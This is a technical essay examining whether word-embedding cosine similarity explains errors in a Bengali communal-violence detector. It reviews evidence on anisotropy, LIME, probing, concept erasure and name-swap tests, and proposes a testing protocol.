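A linear classifier, such as BERT's head, multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a weight and adds up the results. It can therefore ignore whatever the vectors have in common. Take the idealised words from earlier, whose vectors m + a and m + b combine a shared part m with word-specific parts a and b, which have length 1 and lie at right angles to m. If c is the cosine of a and b, let the weights be

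w = (a − b) / (1 − c)

These weights are at right angles to m, so m adds nothing to either score:

w·(m + a) = (1 − c) / (1 − c) = 1

w·(m + b) = (c − 1) / (1 − c) = −1

This works for any c below 1 and any length of m. If a and b are unrelated, the two words have a cosine of 0.94 when m has length 4 and 0.9999 when m has length 100, but their scores are 1 and −1 in both cases.

Subtracting m from both vectors would lower the cosine from 0.94 to 0 without making the words any easier to classify. A linear classifier usually adds a constant k to its score, and

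w·x + k = w·(x − m) + (k + w·m)

A classifier can produce the same labels from the corrected vectors as from the original ones by changing only its constant term. Two encoders could therefore have average cosines as far apart as BanglaBERT's and mBERT's and still support classifiers that assign the same labels.

Separating two points is much easier than separating thousands of comments, which a detector has to do. "Muslim" appears in both classes, and the label depends on whom a comment attacks. Even if an encoder kept "Muslim" and "human" perfectly distinct, the detector would still have to learn most of what determines the label.

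### When closeness does cause mistakes

A small difference between vectors is a problem if the vectors vary a lot from sentence to sentence. In the example above, the specific parts of two unrelated words are √2, or 1.41, apart. Suppose sentence-to-sentence variation along the line between them follows a bell curve. A boundary halfway between the words then puts about 2% of their uses on the wrong side if the standard deviation is 0.35, and about 16% if it is 0.7. Doubling the length of m raises the cosine from 0.94 to 0.98 but changes neither percentage.

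The cosine matters more when all vectors have the same length, and BERT's layers rescale their vectors to roughly similar lengths. At length 1, two vectors are √(2 − 2cos) apart, which is 0.97 for a cosine of 0.53 but only 0.35 for a cosine of 0.94. If the variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both encoders, about 4% of uses fall on the wrong side of the boundary at the higher cosine and almost none do at the lower one. But the variation may well be smaller in the encoder with the higher cosine, since a large shared part takes up most of each vector's length and leaves less for differences of any kind.

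A narrow gap also makes learning harder. The classifier needs more labelled examples to find the right direction, and larger weights to turn a small difference into a confident score. This could well affect a class with 62 comments, but it is a less convincing explanation for confusion between Religio-communal and Noncommunal, the two largest classes in the original data.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, provide direct evidence that a classifier can make more mistakes when the gaps between labels are narrower. They fine-tuned BERT on one of three tasks, froze it, and trained a new classifier on its vectors to label the function of prepositions, such as "in" or "for", in English sentences. They also measured the distance between each label's examples and those of the nearest other label.

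| Task used to fine-tune BERT | Average change in distance to the nearest label | Accuracy on preposition function |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition function | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| Preposition role, a similar task | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Labelling parts of speech puts all prepositions in one category, so this training moved them closer together. A linear classifier could still separate all the labels perfectly in the data that Zhou and Srikumar examined, yet accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points. The narrower gaps may not be the only cause, because the training may also have discarded information about prepositions. Still, Khondoker and colleagues are right that closeness can hurt a classifier. To show that it hurt theirs, they would have to measure the distance between the two classes of comments, which the cosines of fourteen word pairs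 do not measure.

### How fine-tuning changes the vectors

Fine-tuning tends to widen the gaps between a task's labels. In four of the five tasks that Zhou and Srikumar studied, a linear classifier could already separate the labels using the standard-sized BERT's vectors before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still pushed every label further from its nearest neighbour. Khondoker and colleagues seem to have measured their cosines before fine-tuning, so the gaps in the finished detector may be wider than those cosines suggest.

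The pretrained vectors still matter after fine-tuning. Zhou and Srikumar found that fine-tuning changed the lower layers only slightly, and that distances between labels in the upper layers still had a correlation above 0.5 with the original distances. In one case, fine-tuning lowered a smaller BERT's accuracy on preposition function from 86.26% to 85.08%.

An encoder can get much better at a task and remain highly anisotropic. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, fine-tuned BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The rank correlation between its scores and people's ratings, multiplied by 100, rose from 54.14 to 84.41. Its isotropy rose from 0.00001 to only 0.004, on a scale where 1 means that the vectors spread evenly in all directions. In most layers, the vector of the start marker, which BERT's head uses as input, was even more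 anisotropic than the other vectors.

They then removed some of the directions along which the vectors vary.

| Directions removed (of 768) | Pretrained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.14 | 84.41 |
| The 12 strongest | 69.20 | 82.14 |
| The 700 weakest | – | 82.93 |

In Rajaee and Pilehvar's experiments, removing the 12 strongest directions helped the pretrained encoder but hurt the fine-tuned one more than removing 700 weak directions did. Fine-tuning had apparently concentrated the information needed for the task in the strongest directions. A correction that makes cosines more meaningful in a pretrained encoder can therefore remove information that the fine-tuned encoder uses. Rajaee and Pilehvar trained BERT on cosine similarity itself, so a comment classifier may distribute its information differently.

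### Vectors at right angles can hold the same information

A low cosine can be as misleading as a high one. Nastase and Merlo found that ELECTRA's start-marker vector and the average of its token vectors have a cosine near zero but work about equally well on many language tasks. The two vectors might have held different but equally useful information, so Nastase and Merlo tested whether a network trained on one kind of vector could use the other.

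The study used 4,004 artificial English sentences with 14 grammatical patterns, which differed in the number of phrases and in whether each phrase was singular or plural. A network compressed each sentence's vector into five numbers, then used these to pick the one sentence out of eight that had the same pattern. In BERT and ELECTRA, a network trained on one kind of vector did about as well when tested on the other. The two kinds must therefore encode the pattern in much the same way, through combinations of coordinates that cosine similarity does not detect.

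This experiment concerns the grammar of whole sentences in encoders that had not been fine-tuned, so it is only indirect evidence about group names. But it undermines the general assumption that the angle between two vectors shows how much information they share.

### Do embedding scores predict behaviour?

In the Bengali study, mBERT had by far the lowest cosines but did no better than BanglaBERT on the two confused classes. Three encoders are too few to show whether lower cosines go with higher scores, since even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in six.

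Larger comparisons exist for association tests, which combine many cosines to measure bias. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of models on static embeddings. They made the embeddings more or less biased, measured that bias with WEAT, and checked whether systems built on the embeddings became more or less biased too. Two of their tasks were detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where they defined bias as a difference in precision or recall between target groups.

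"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" compared WEAT, a bias score computed from cosine similarities, with gaps in model performance between groups, and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. In English hate speech detection, the correlation between WEAT and the gap in recall was moderately positive when the researchers altered the finished embeddings and moderately negative when they altered the training text. For Spanish hate speech against migrants, a positive correlation appeared only under one narrow set of conditions, and the researchers suspect it was noise. The clearest relationship was in working out which person a pronoun refers to, but it appeared only with word2vec.

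*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) objects that the WEAT tests and the measures of the systems' behaviour mostly concerned different biases. For example, an embedding that links women with families does not necessarily cause a detector to miss abuse of women. The objection is reasonable, and an earlier study of contextual encoders tested how much it helps to match the biases more closely.

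Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, fine-tuned 19 language models to detect toxic comments and hate speech. They measured how much the false alarm rate varied between groups and correlated this with how much the groups' CEAT scores varied. They then repeated the test, replacing CEAT's usual pleasant and unpleasant words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words based on real comments.

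| Groups | Toxic comments, usual words | Toxic comments, matched words | Hate speech, usual words | Hate speech, matched words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Race | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Religion | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

Matching the words raised all six correlations, so part of the earlier failure probably came from comparing different biases. But most remained weak. With 19 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only one of the six does. The correlation for religion and hate speech is 0.43, which means the embedding score accounts for about 18% of the variation in false-alarm gaps.

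The choice of bias measure is also a problem. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that different measures of bias inside language models often give conflicting results when researchers change the sentence templates or the way they extract vectors.

Bias seems to carry over more reliably when researchers measure it the same way at both stages. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in how often four text-generating models chose an answer for different groups, both when the models simply continued a text and when they followed a prompt. The correlations between the two sets of values were at least 0.94 for gender and 0.69 for religion. But the measure describes what the models chose, not how close their vectors were, and prompting, unlike fine-tuning a detector, does not change a model's parameters.

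Even a strong association in a model's answers may not affect its decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight large language models how likely people with certain Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. The models then scored applications that were identical except for the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 points higher than common ones on a 100-point scale of status, but scored their applications almost the same. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.633). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study doesn't establish how often strong associations fail to affect decisions.

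*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports mixed results in research since Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, with weak links under fine-tuning and stronger ones under prompting. The Bengali detector is a fine-tuned classifier, and a single cosine is a cruder measure than any of these association scores. Khondoker and colleagues would therefore need evidence from their own classifier to link its cosines to its errors.

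### What LIME measures

The Bengali study does contain such evidence, in an error analysis based on a method called LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME as a way to explain a single prediction by any classifier. For a comment, it makes many copies with random words deleted and records the probability that the classifier gives to a label for each copy. It then fits a simple formula to these probabilities, giving more importance to copies that are closer to the original:

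g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β_d z_d

Here zⱼ is 1 if word j remains in the copy and 0 otherwise. The weight βⱼ estimates how much word j raises the probability of the label in that comment.

The formula adds the effects of individual words, so it can miss the effect of combining them. Suppose two classifiers give these probabilities that a comment threatens Hindus.

| Words kept | Classifier A | Classifier B |
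|---|---|---|
| "Hindu" and "burn" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Hindu" only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "burn" only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Classifier A raises its score for the group's name alone, while classifier B raises it only when the name and the violence term appear together. If all four versions count equally, the best-fitting formula gives "Hindu" and "burn" a weight of 0.4 each in both classifiers. A high LIME weight for "Hindu" therefore does not by itself show that a classifier flags harmless mentions of Hindus.

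Deleting words also produces text unlike the classifier's training data. *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that a classifier's predictions are unreliable on such fragments, such as "movie bad" from "The movie was bad". This problem may be less serious in the Bengali study because Khondoker and colleagues removed punctuation and common function words before training, so their classifier was trained on clipped sentences. However, their printed LIME examples contain punctuation, which suggests that they may have run LIME on comments they had not cleaned this way.

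LIME deletes words at random, so its weights can change from one run to the next. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes this instability as well documented. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) adds that small changes in the input can also alter the explanation, and that LIME's simple formula may not match the classifier well.

LIME works as intended for simple classifiers. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that when the classifier is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the true effects of the features, although poor settings can make it miss important ones. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that a word's weight is approximately its coefficient in the classifier multiplied by its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. These guarantees do not cover a fine-tuned BanglaBERT,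 which is far from linear.

### What the Bengali error analysis shows

Khondoker and colleagues used LIME to list the ten terms that pushed their classifier most strongly towards the Religio-communal label. These were "Hindu", "infidel", "Muslim", "of Hindus", "Islam", "Quran", "of Islam", "Muslims", "destruction" and "of Allah".

This list is hard to reconcile with the cosine explanation. It includes "Muslim", "Hindu", "Islam" and "infidel", which all had cosines of at least 0.88 with "human" in BanglaBERT, but not "human" itself. If the classifier could not distinguish "Muslim" from "human", the two words should affect its predictions similarly. "Human" may still have had some effect, since the study lists only the top ten words. But the list suggests that the classifier could distinguish religious words from neutral ones and relied too heavily on the religious words.

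The team also found words from the list in 65% of the Noncommunal comments that the classifier had wrongly labelled Religio-communal. They suggest that these words may have caused the errors. One such comment attacks an individual, accusing them of insulting Islam and Muslims to get a German visa, but LIME shows that "Muslim", "Islam" and "Christian" pushed the classifier towards the Religio-communal label.

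The 65% figure is hard to interpret unless we know what share of all Noncommunal comments contain such words. If that share is 15%, comments with such words are about ten times as likely as the others to be mislabeled. If it is 50%, they are about twice as likely, and if it is 65%, the two groups are equally likely. The study does not report the share, which could be substantial because comments that call on Allah to punish politicians count as Noncommunal.

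When the classifier made the opposite mistake, labelling Religio-communal comments as Noncommunal, the team found that "kill", "destruction" and "God's curse" pushed it towards both labels, which they see as a source of confusion. But a good classifier should behave in much the same way, because both labels are for violent comments and a word like "kill" is evidence of violence. The classifier then has to identify the target from the rest of the comment, and its mistakes suggest that it often failed to.

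In their example, a commenter is waiting for Allah to send his wrath upon "these leaders". They present the comment as one that the classifier got wrong, apparently by labelling it Noncommunal. But Noncommunal seems to be the correct label under the guidelines unless these were religious leaders, so the annotators may have made the mistake.

Annotation problems account for some of the errors. Khondoker and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 300 mistakes by their best model and found annotation problems in 54, or 18%. Given the sample size, the share among all the mistakes is probably between 14% and 22%. Some of these comments had clearly wrong labels. For example, one joke turns a proverb about inviting trouble into one about bringing in the Rohingya. Annotators had marked it as non-violent, but the classifier labelled it Ethno-communal with a score of 0.94. Other comments were impossible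 to judge without context. Annotators had labelled one of these, a rhyme about a fox that draws a rooster on a wall and licks it, as Noncommunal violence.

The sample covered mistakes of every kind, so the share explained by problem annotations could be higher or lower for the two confused classes. The study does not report whether the reviewers knew the classifier's answer, which might have influenced their judgement. Even so, the problem annotations do not explain 82% of the mistakes.

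### Group names as shortcuts

A classifier that relies too much on group names will mislabel harmless comments that mention a group. The older detectors that Röttger and colleagues tested with HateCheck did this. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) reports the same problem in classifiers tested on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mentioned groups but contained no hate speech except in quotations. Removing group names from the classifiers' input reduced the false alarms but made the classifiers worse at detecting real hate speech.

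The names are therefore useful evidence only in combination with the rest of the text. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) distinguishes two ways a word can matter to a label. A name is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the label, and sufficient to the extent that the label stays the same when the other words change. In a good Bengali detector, the name of a religious group would often be necessary for the Religio-communal label but never sufficient. LIME weights do not separate the two, as the example with "Hindu" and "burn" shows.

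To treat "Muslim" as a warning sign, a classifier has to distinguish it from "human", which is almost the opposite of what the cosine explanation describes. This kind of shortcut can arise whenever a group's name appears much more often in one class of training comments than in the others, whatever the cosines are, so moving the two words further apart would not remove it.

Recent large language models depend less on such shortcuts, but a group's name can still change their answers. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on 421 HateCheck sentence patterns, changing only the name of the group. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless texts) above 0.95. Differences between groups in false alarms largely disappeared when only the group's name varied. Many of the remaining differences in the full test came from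 slurs that members of a group use about themselves, which the test includes for only some groups.

Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them, Hy4 Preview, classed "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but treated the same sentence about women as dislike of one person. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 sentence patterns on which it missed hatred of women. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the gap in miss rates.

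A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Wang and Song tested only English. But the mistake resembles the one in the Bengali study, where the classifier also had to decide whether a comment attacked a group or an individual. Hy4 evidently recognised the word "women", since it mentioned gender in some of its explanations. It misjudged whom the sentence was about, which depends on how the name combines with the words around it.

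## Tests that support a stronger conclusion

A cosine can show that "Muslim" and "human" are closer together than most word pairs in the same encoder, once researchers center the vectors and compare the result with random pairs of similar frequency. A linear probe can show that a classifier could still tell the two words apart. To find out whether a particular model uses that difference, a researcher has to change the text or something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

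### Linear probes and control tasks

A researcher can train a linear probe on vectors from a model whose parameters stay fixed. If the probe labels new vectors correctly, those vectors contain the distinction in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

But a probe may also do well because it has memorised a lot during its own training. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second, meaningless task. The real task was to label words with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from the first layer of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so "ran" might always count as a preposition. Grammar cannot help with such labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is

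selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same network learned random labels almost as well. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower on ELMo's second layer than on the first (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

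A linear probe can almost always split nine vectors with 768 coordinates into any two sets, including random ones. Separating the Bengali study's seven religious words from its two neutral ones would therefore be no evidence that the encoder distinguishes them, unless the probe also worked on words it wasn't trained on.

Researchers still regularly use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, presents them as the baseline for probes. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built one by giving each word in a labelled collection a random part of speech, a method that would also work for Bengali.

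A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a language model's internal states would succeed in an intervention. States from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it. In the Bengali data, a researcher could shuffle the Religio-communal and Noncommunal labels among comments that contain the same religious word. A probe that beat this control would have to be using more than the word itself.

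Low selectivity can come from the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective of the probes compared. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on random labels. A vector that identifies its word supplies much of the information the random task requires.

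### Removing a distinction from the vectors

Even a selective probe can detect information that the model does not use. A classifier's head computes its scores by multiplying a vector by a set of weights. If those weights are at right angles to the direction the probe found, moving the vector along that direction does not change the scores.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore removed information from BERT's vectors and measured the effect on its word predictions. If a probe relies on a direction d of length 1, the vector h without that direction is

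h′ = h − (d·h)d

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along d = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). A new probe may find the same distinction in another direction, so the team repeated the step until a linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, about 94% of BERT's word predictions were correct.

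| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction afterwards | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Types of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not make BERT's predictions worse. However, BERT had the correct word in its input and mostly had to reproduce it. When BERT could not see the word, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did (57.5%). Removing phrase starts also had a larger effect in some middle layers. A finding that a model does not use some information therefore holds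 only for the layer and task tested.

Removal can do a lot of damage, as the results for grammatical relations show. Taking out 738 of 768 directions left only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct label for the missing property and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered almost completely for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had probably deleted unrelated information too.

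### A smaller change to the vectors

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that changes the vectors as little as possible. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. Removing a distinction between two classes therefore takes only one direction:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors, W whitens the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the class, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Suppose comments about Hindus have an average vector of (4, 1), an equal number of comments about Muslims have an average of (4, −1), and the two coordinates vary independently. After the change, both averages are (4, 0).

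To remove information about parts of speech from BERT, this method removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the older one removed 360. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT uses that information, because the older one harmed word prediction most at layer 6 and this one at layer 11. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. A cruder method raised it to 3.24, which would have made the model look more than twice as dependent on parts of speech.

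Removing a group's identity from vectors is harder when it correlates with the label a classifier predicts. In another test, *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. A classifier that predicted people's professions lost little accuracy (79.3% to 77.3%), and the gap between its rates of correctly identifying men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But after the researchers retrained the classifier on the altered vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

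He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that some such conflict is unavoidable. Suppose that 60% of comments naming a religious group are Religio-communal, against 5% of other comments, and call the difference β, here 0.55. Suppose too that among comments with the same label, no linear score differs on average between those that name a group and those that do not. Any linear score then has one average, m₁, for Religio-communal comments and another, m₀, for the rest. Between comments that name a group and comments that do not, the average score differs by

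β(m₁ − m₀)

This is also zero only if m₁ equals m₀, in which case the score no longer helps to predict the label. Removing group names from the whole collection therefore either destroys the linear evidence for the label or leaves the names detectable among comments that share a label. If a Bengali detector got worse after such a removal, its reliance on names would be only one possible explanation. He and colleagues ran their experiments on images, but the algebra applies to any vectors. Their method equalises the averages separately within each label, and on chest X-rays it recovered most of the accuracy that *LEACE* had removed.

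### Social groups inside large language models

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, applied probes and interventions to three models much larger than BERT, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained linear probes to recognise which of several ethnic groups a toxic statement was about, and accuracy was around 75% in all three models. They then looked for individual neurons whose output vectors had a high cosine with a probe's direction, and reversed and amplified their activity while the model ran. Some biased predictions changed, but substantial bias remained, so this information is evidently spread over many more units. The team used cosine to choose which neurons to test, and the intervention to measure how much those neurons affected the predictions.

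Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared how Mistral-7B represents groups with how those groups answered an American opinion survey. The study covered 169 combinations of traits, such as Asian Hindus, and measured how far apart the groups were in their survey answers and in the model, using cosine distance. In the parts of the model that matched the survey best, the two sets of distances had a rank correlation of up to 0.63. For combinations of race and religion it was only 0.21 to 0.32, and in one part of the model, rewording the prompt changed it from 0.16 to 0.45.

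Mistral-7B barely used this arrangement. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved its predicted survey answers by about 0.004, while their average error was about 0.37. Robbani also copied the model's internal activity on a prompt about one group into its processing of a prompt about another. The effect was clearest for combinations of race and political ideology, which the model arranged less accurately than most. He ran this experiment on one model, and copying activity at one layer can miss information that other layers duplicate.

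The evidence on how models associate religion with violence is still correlational. *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* found that, in all five models tested, Islam shared more internal features with crime-related prompts than any of the other four religions did, though in Llama 3.1 8B it shared 12 and the next religions shared 11. The study did not switch any of these features off, so it does not show whether they affect what the models write.

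The reasoning behind these tests also applies to large language models, but the vector may need to be taken differently. Most text-generating models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Therefore, in "Muslims must leave our town", the vector for "Muslims" contains nothing about the demand to leave. Robbani instead used the vector for the last token of each prompt, and Hu and colleagues averaged the vectors for all tokens.

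### Swapping names in the text

The simplest intervention needs no access to the model's vectors. A researcher writes sentences with a gap, fills the gap with different names and compares the labels. The expected result depends on the labelling scheme, and under the Bengali guidelines it would probably be as follows.

| Sentence | "Hindus" | "Muslims" | "people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will burn the shops of these ___ | Religio-communal | Religio-communal | Noncommunal |
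| We will visit the shops of these ___ | No label | No label | No label |

This directly tests Khondoker and colleagues' explanation. If their detector treated "Muslims" and "people" as the same word, it would give the threat the same label whichever word appeared in it. A detector that used religious names as a shortcut would instead flag the sentence about a harmless visit when it mentioned Hindus or Muslims.

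HateCheck extends the idea to a suite of templates. Each type of sentence isolates one difficulty, such as negation, so a low score on that type indicates a particular weakness. Native speakers would need to write a Bengali suite, because names take endings in Bengali and a literal translation may sound odd. The suite should also use the same sentences for every group, so that the templates cannot cause a difference between groups.

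Templates are usually short and tidy and test only the difficulties their writers thought of, so a detector can pass them and still fail on real comments. If swapping one name for another doesn't change the result, the model may have recognised both names and correctly treated them alike, or it may have ignored the name. Comparing otherwise identical threats containing "Muslims" and "people", where the label should change, helps to distinguish these cases.

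### Measuring how closely a writer identifies with a group

None of these tests shows which group a writer belongs to. *Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS)* (Wright, An and Ahn, 2025) addresses a related question with a score designed to estimate identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group or cause that psychologists have linked to self-sacrifice and violence. The score measures how easily words for the self, the group and the family replace each other in a text.

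The method hides words such as "I" and "me" and has ModernBERT, a recent encoder, estimate how well group words would fit in the gaps. It then hides the group words and tests the self words in their place. The score in each direction is

S = (1/M) Σ P(w)^0.5

where M is the number of gaps and the sum covers every candidate word w in every gap. The square root gives small probabilities more influence. With one candidate word, two gaps and probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01, S is (0.2 + 0.1)/2, or 0.15. The two directions, S₁ and S₂, combine in the same way as precision and recall do in F1:

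f = 2S₁S₂ / (S₁ + S₂)

If the other direction scores 0.05, f is 0.075. A fourth measure tests whether family words such as "brother" fit where the writer mentioned the group.

CLIFS feeds these four measures into a classifier together with word counts, sentence embeddings and the predictions of a fine-tuned ModernBERT. The team tested it on essays in which 871 people described their relationship to their country, religion or university, and compared the results with a fusion questionnaire. Its macro F1 for sorting people into low, medium and high fusion was 0.66, against 0.62 for the best alternative. Removing the four word-exchange measures lowered performance by 8.4%, and removing the fine-tuned model's predictions lowered it by 13.8%.

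Wright and colleagues also report that CLIFS improved the prediction of violence risk by more than 240%. That figure compares its F1 of 0.62 with 0.18, the score for always choosing one class. A classifier trained on the older method's features reached 0.53. The texts came from only 15 manifestos, and passages from the same manifesto could appear in both the training and test sets, so the classifier may have worked partly by identifying the authors.

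A follow-up study, *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (Wright, Lane and Shults, 2026), tested CLIFS on English texts about religion from Britain and Singapore. Its scores correlated with the questionnaire at between 0.31 and 0.55 for online participants, in samples of 21 to 58 texts, and at 0.37 for 33 interviews. The alternatives mostly did worse. All three authors have positions at CulturePulse, which funded the study.

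The follow-up also compared manifestos by ideological attackers and writers with those by four attackers, or pairs of attackers, motivated by personal grievances. The authors expected less fusion in the grievance texts but found about the same amount. In passages with high fusion, group words fitted more easily in place of "I" in the grievance texts than in the ideological ones. But the median for the ideological texts was exactly 0, probably because most of those passages contained no "I" or "me" to replace, so the difference may partly reflect how often the writers mentioned themselves.

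CLIFS takes a word's context into account, which a cosine between two isolated words cannot do. However, it measures a writer's attachment to a group, not whether a model separates two groups. A Bengali version also could not simply use the standard BanglaBERT, because that model does not predict masked words.

### A protocol for "Hindu", "Muslim" and "human"

To test whether BanglaBERT, and a detector built on it, separate these three Bengali words, a researcher would first collect 100 comments containing each word and standardise the text. The researcher would then extract the word's vector from every layer, averaging the vectors of its subword pieces and excluding special tokens. Ten comments might be enough for a stable average, but a permutation test benefits from more.

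A researcher can build the baselines from about 500 other nouns, with 100 comments for each, and center the vectors in each layer by subtracting these nouns' average vector. The researcher then compares each test pair with 1,000 random pairs and with pairs whose words match the test pair's in frequency. For "Muslim" and "human", twenty nouns about as frequent as "Muslim" and twenty about as frequent as "human" give 400 matched pairs. Both words name people, so also comparing "human" with "teacher" and "farmer" would show whether "Muslim" is any closer to "human" than other words for people are.

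It is also worth reporting the cosines without centering, because in Robbani's study centering raised the correlation with the survey across all groups from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered it within each of the three types of group he checked. If one coordinate accounts for more than about 1% of the total variance, Parupudi's results suggest comparing the vectors by rank too.

A permutation test can then check whether "human" is closer to one religious group than to the other. The difference to test is

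D = cos(Muslim, human) − cos(Hindu, human)

The researcher mixes the 200 vectors for "Muslim" and "Hindu", splits them at random into two sets of 100 and recomputes D, repeating this 9,999 times. If 120 of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction, p is 121/10,000, or 0.012. Testing 12 layers gives 12 chances of a false positive. Robbani handled a similar problem by comparing the largest real result with the largest result from each shuffle. A significant difference could still come from the comments around the two names, so the researcher also needs to repeat the test with both names in the same sentences.

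For the probe, Bengali speakers choose 300 sentences in which all three words make sense, half of them threats and half harmless. The researcher trains the probe to distinguish the "Muslim" versions from the "human" versions of 200 sentences, then tests it on the other 100. It will almost certainly succeed on the word's own vector. Testing it on the start marker's vector in the last layer of the fine-tuned detector is more useful, because the head receives only that vector. As a control, the researcher can swap the labels in a random half of the sentences, in both the training and test sets, which should bring accuracy down to about 50%. A control task that assigns random labels to words cannot work with only two words, because swapping their labels leaves the same distinction.

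The detector then labels all three versions of the same 300 sentences. Suppose it labels 18 of the 150 threats Religio-communal only when they name Hindus, and 6 only when they name Muslims. The choice of name makes no difference for the other 126. If neither name made that label more likely, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
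|---|---|
| "Muslim" and "human" score near the middle of the matched pairs | The high raw cosine reflects the encoder's baseline |
| They score above 99% of the matched pairs | The encoder places the two words unusually close together |
| The probe on the start marker does well on new sentences | The head receives enough information to separate the words |
| The probe does well, but threats keep the same label with "Muslims" and "people" | The detector has the distinction but does not use it for the label |
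| Threats change from Religio-communal to Noncommunal with "people" | The detector separates the words and uses the difference correctly |
| Harmless sentences become Religio-communal with either religious name | The detector uses religious names as a shortcut |
| Threats get different labels with "Hindus" and "Muslims" | The detector treats the two groups unequally |

If the labels change, the researcher can remove the average difference between the "Muslim" and "human" versions from one layer at a time to find out where the detector relies on it. For comparison, the researcher can remove a random direction from the same layer.

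If Khondoker and colleagues' explanation is right, the cosine should be higher than those of nearly all the matched pairs, a probe on the start marker should score close to 50%, and the detector should label threats against "people" Religio-communal about as often as threats against "Muslims". A high cosine would count against the explanation if the probe succeeded and the detector changed its labels correctly.
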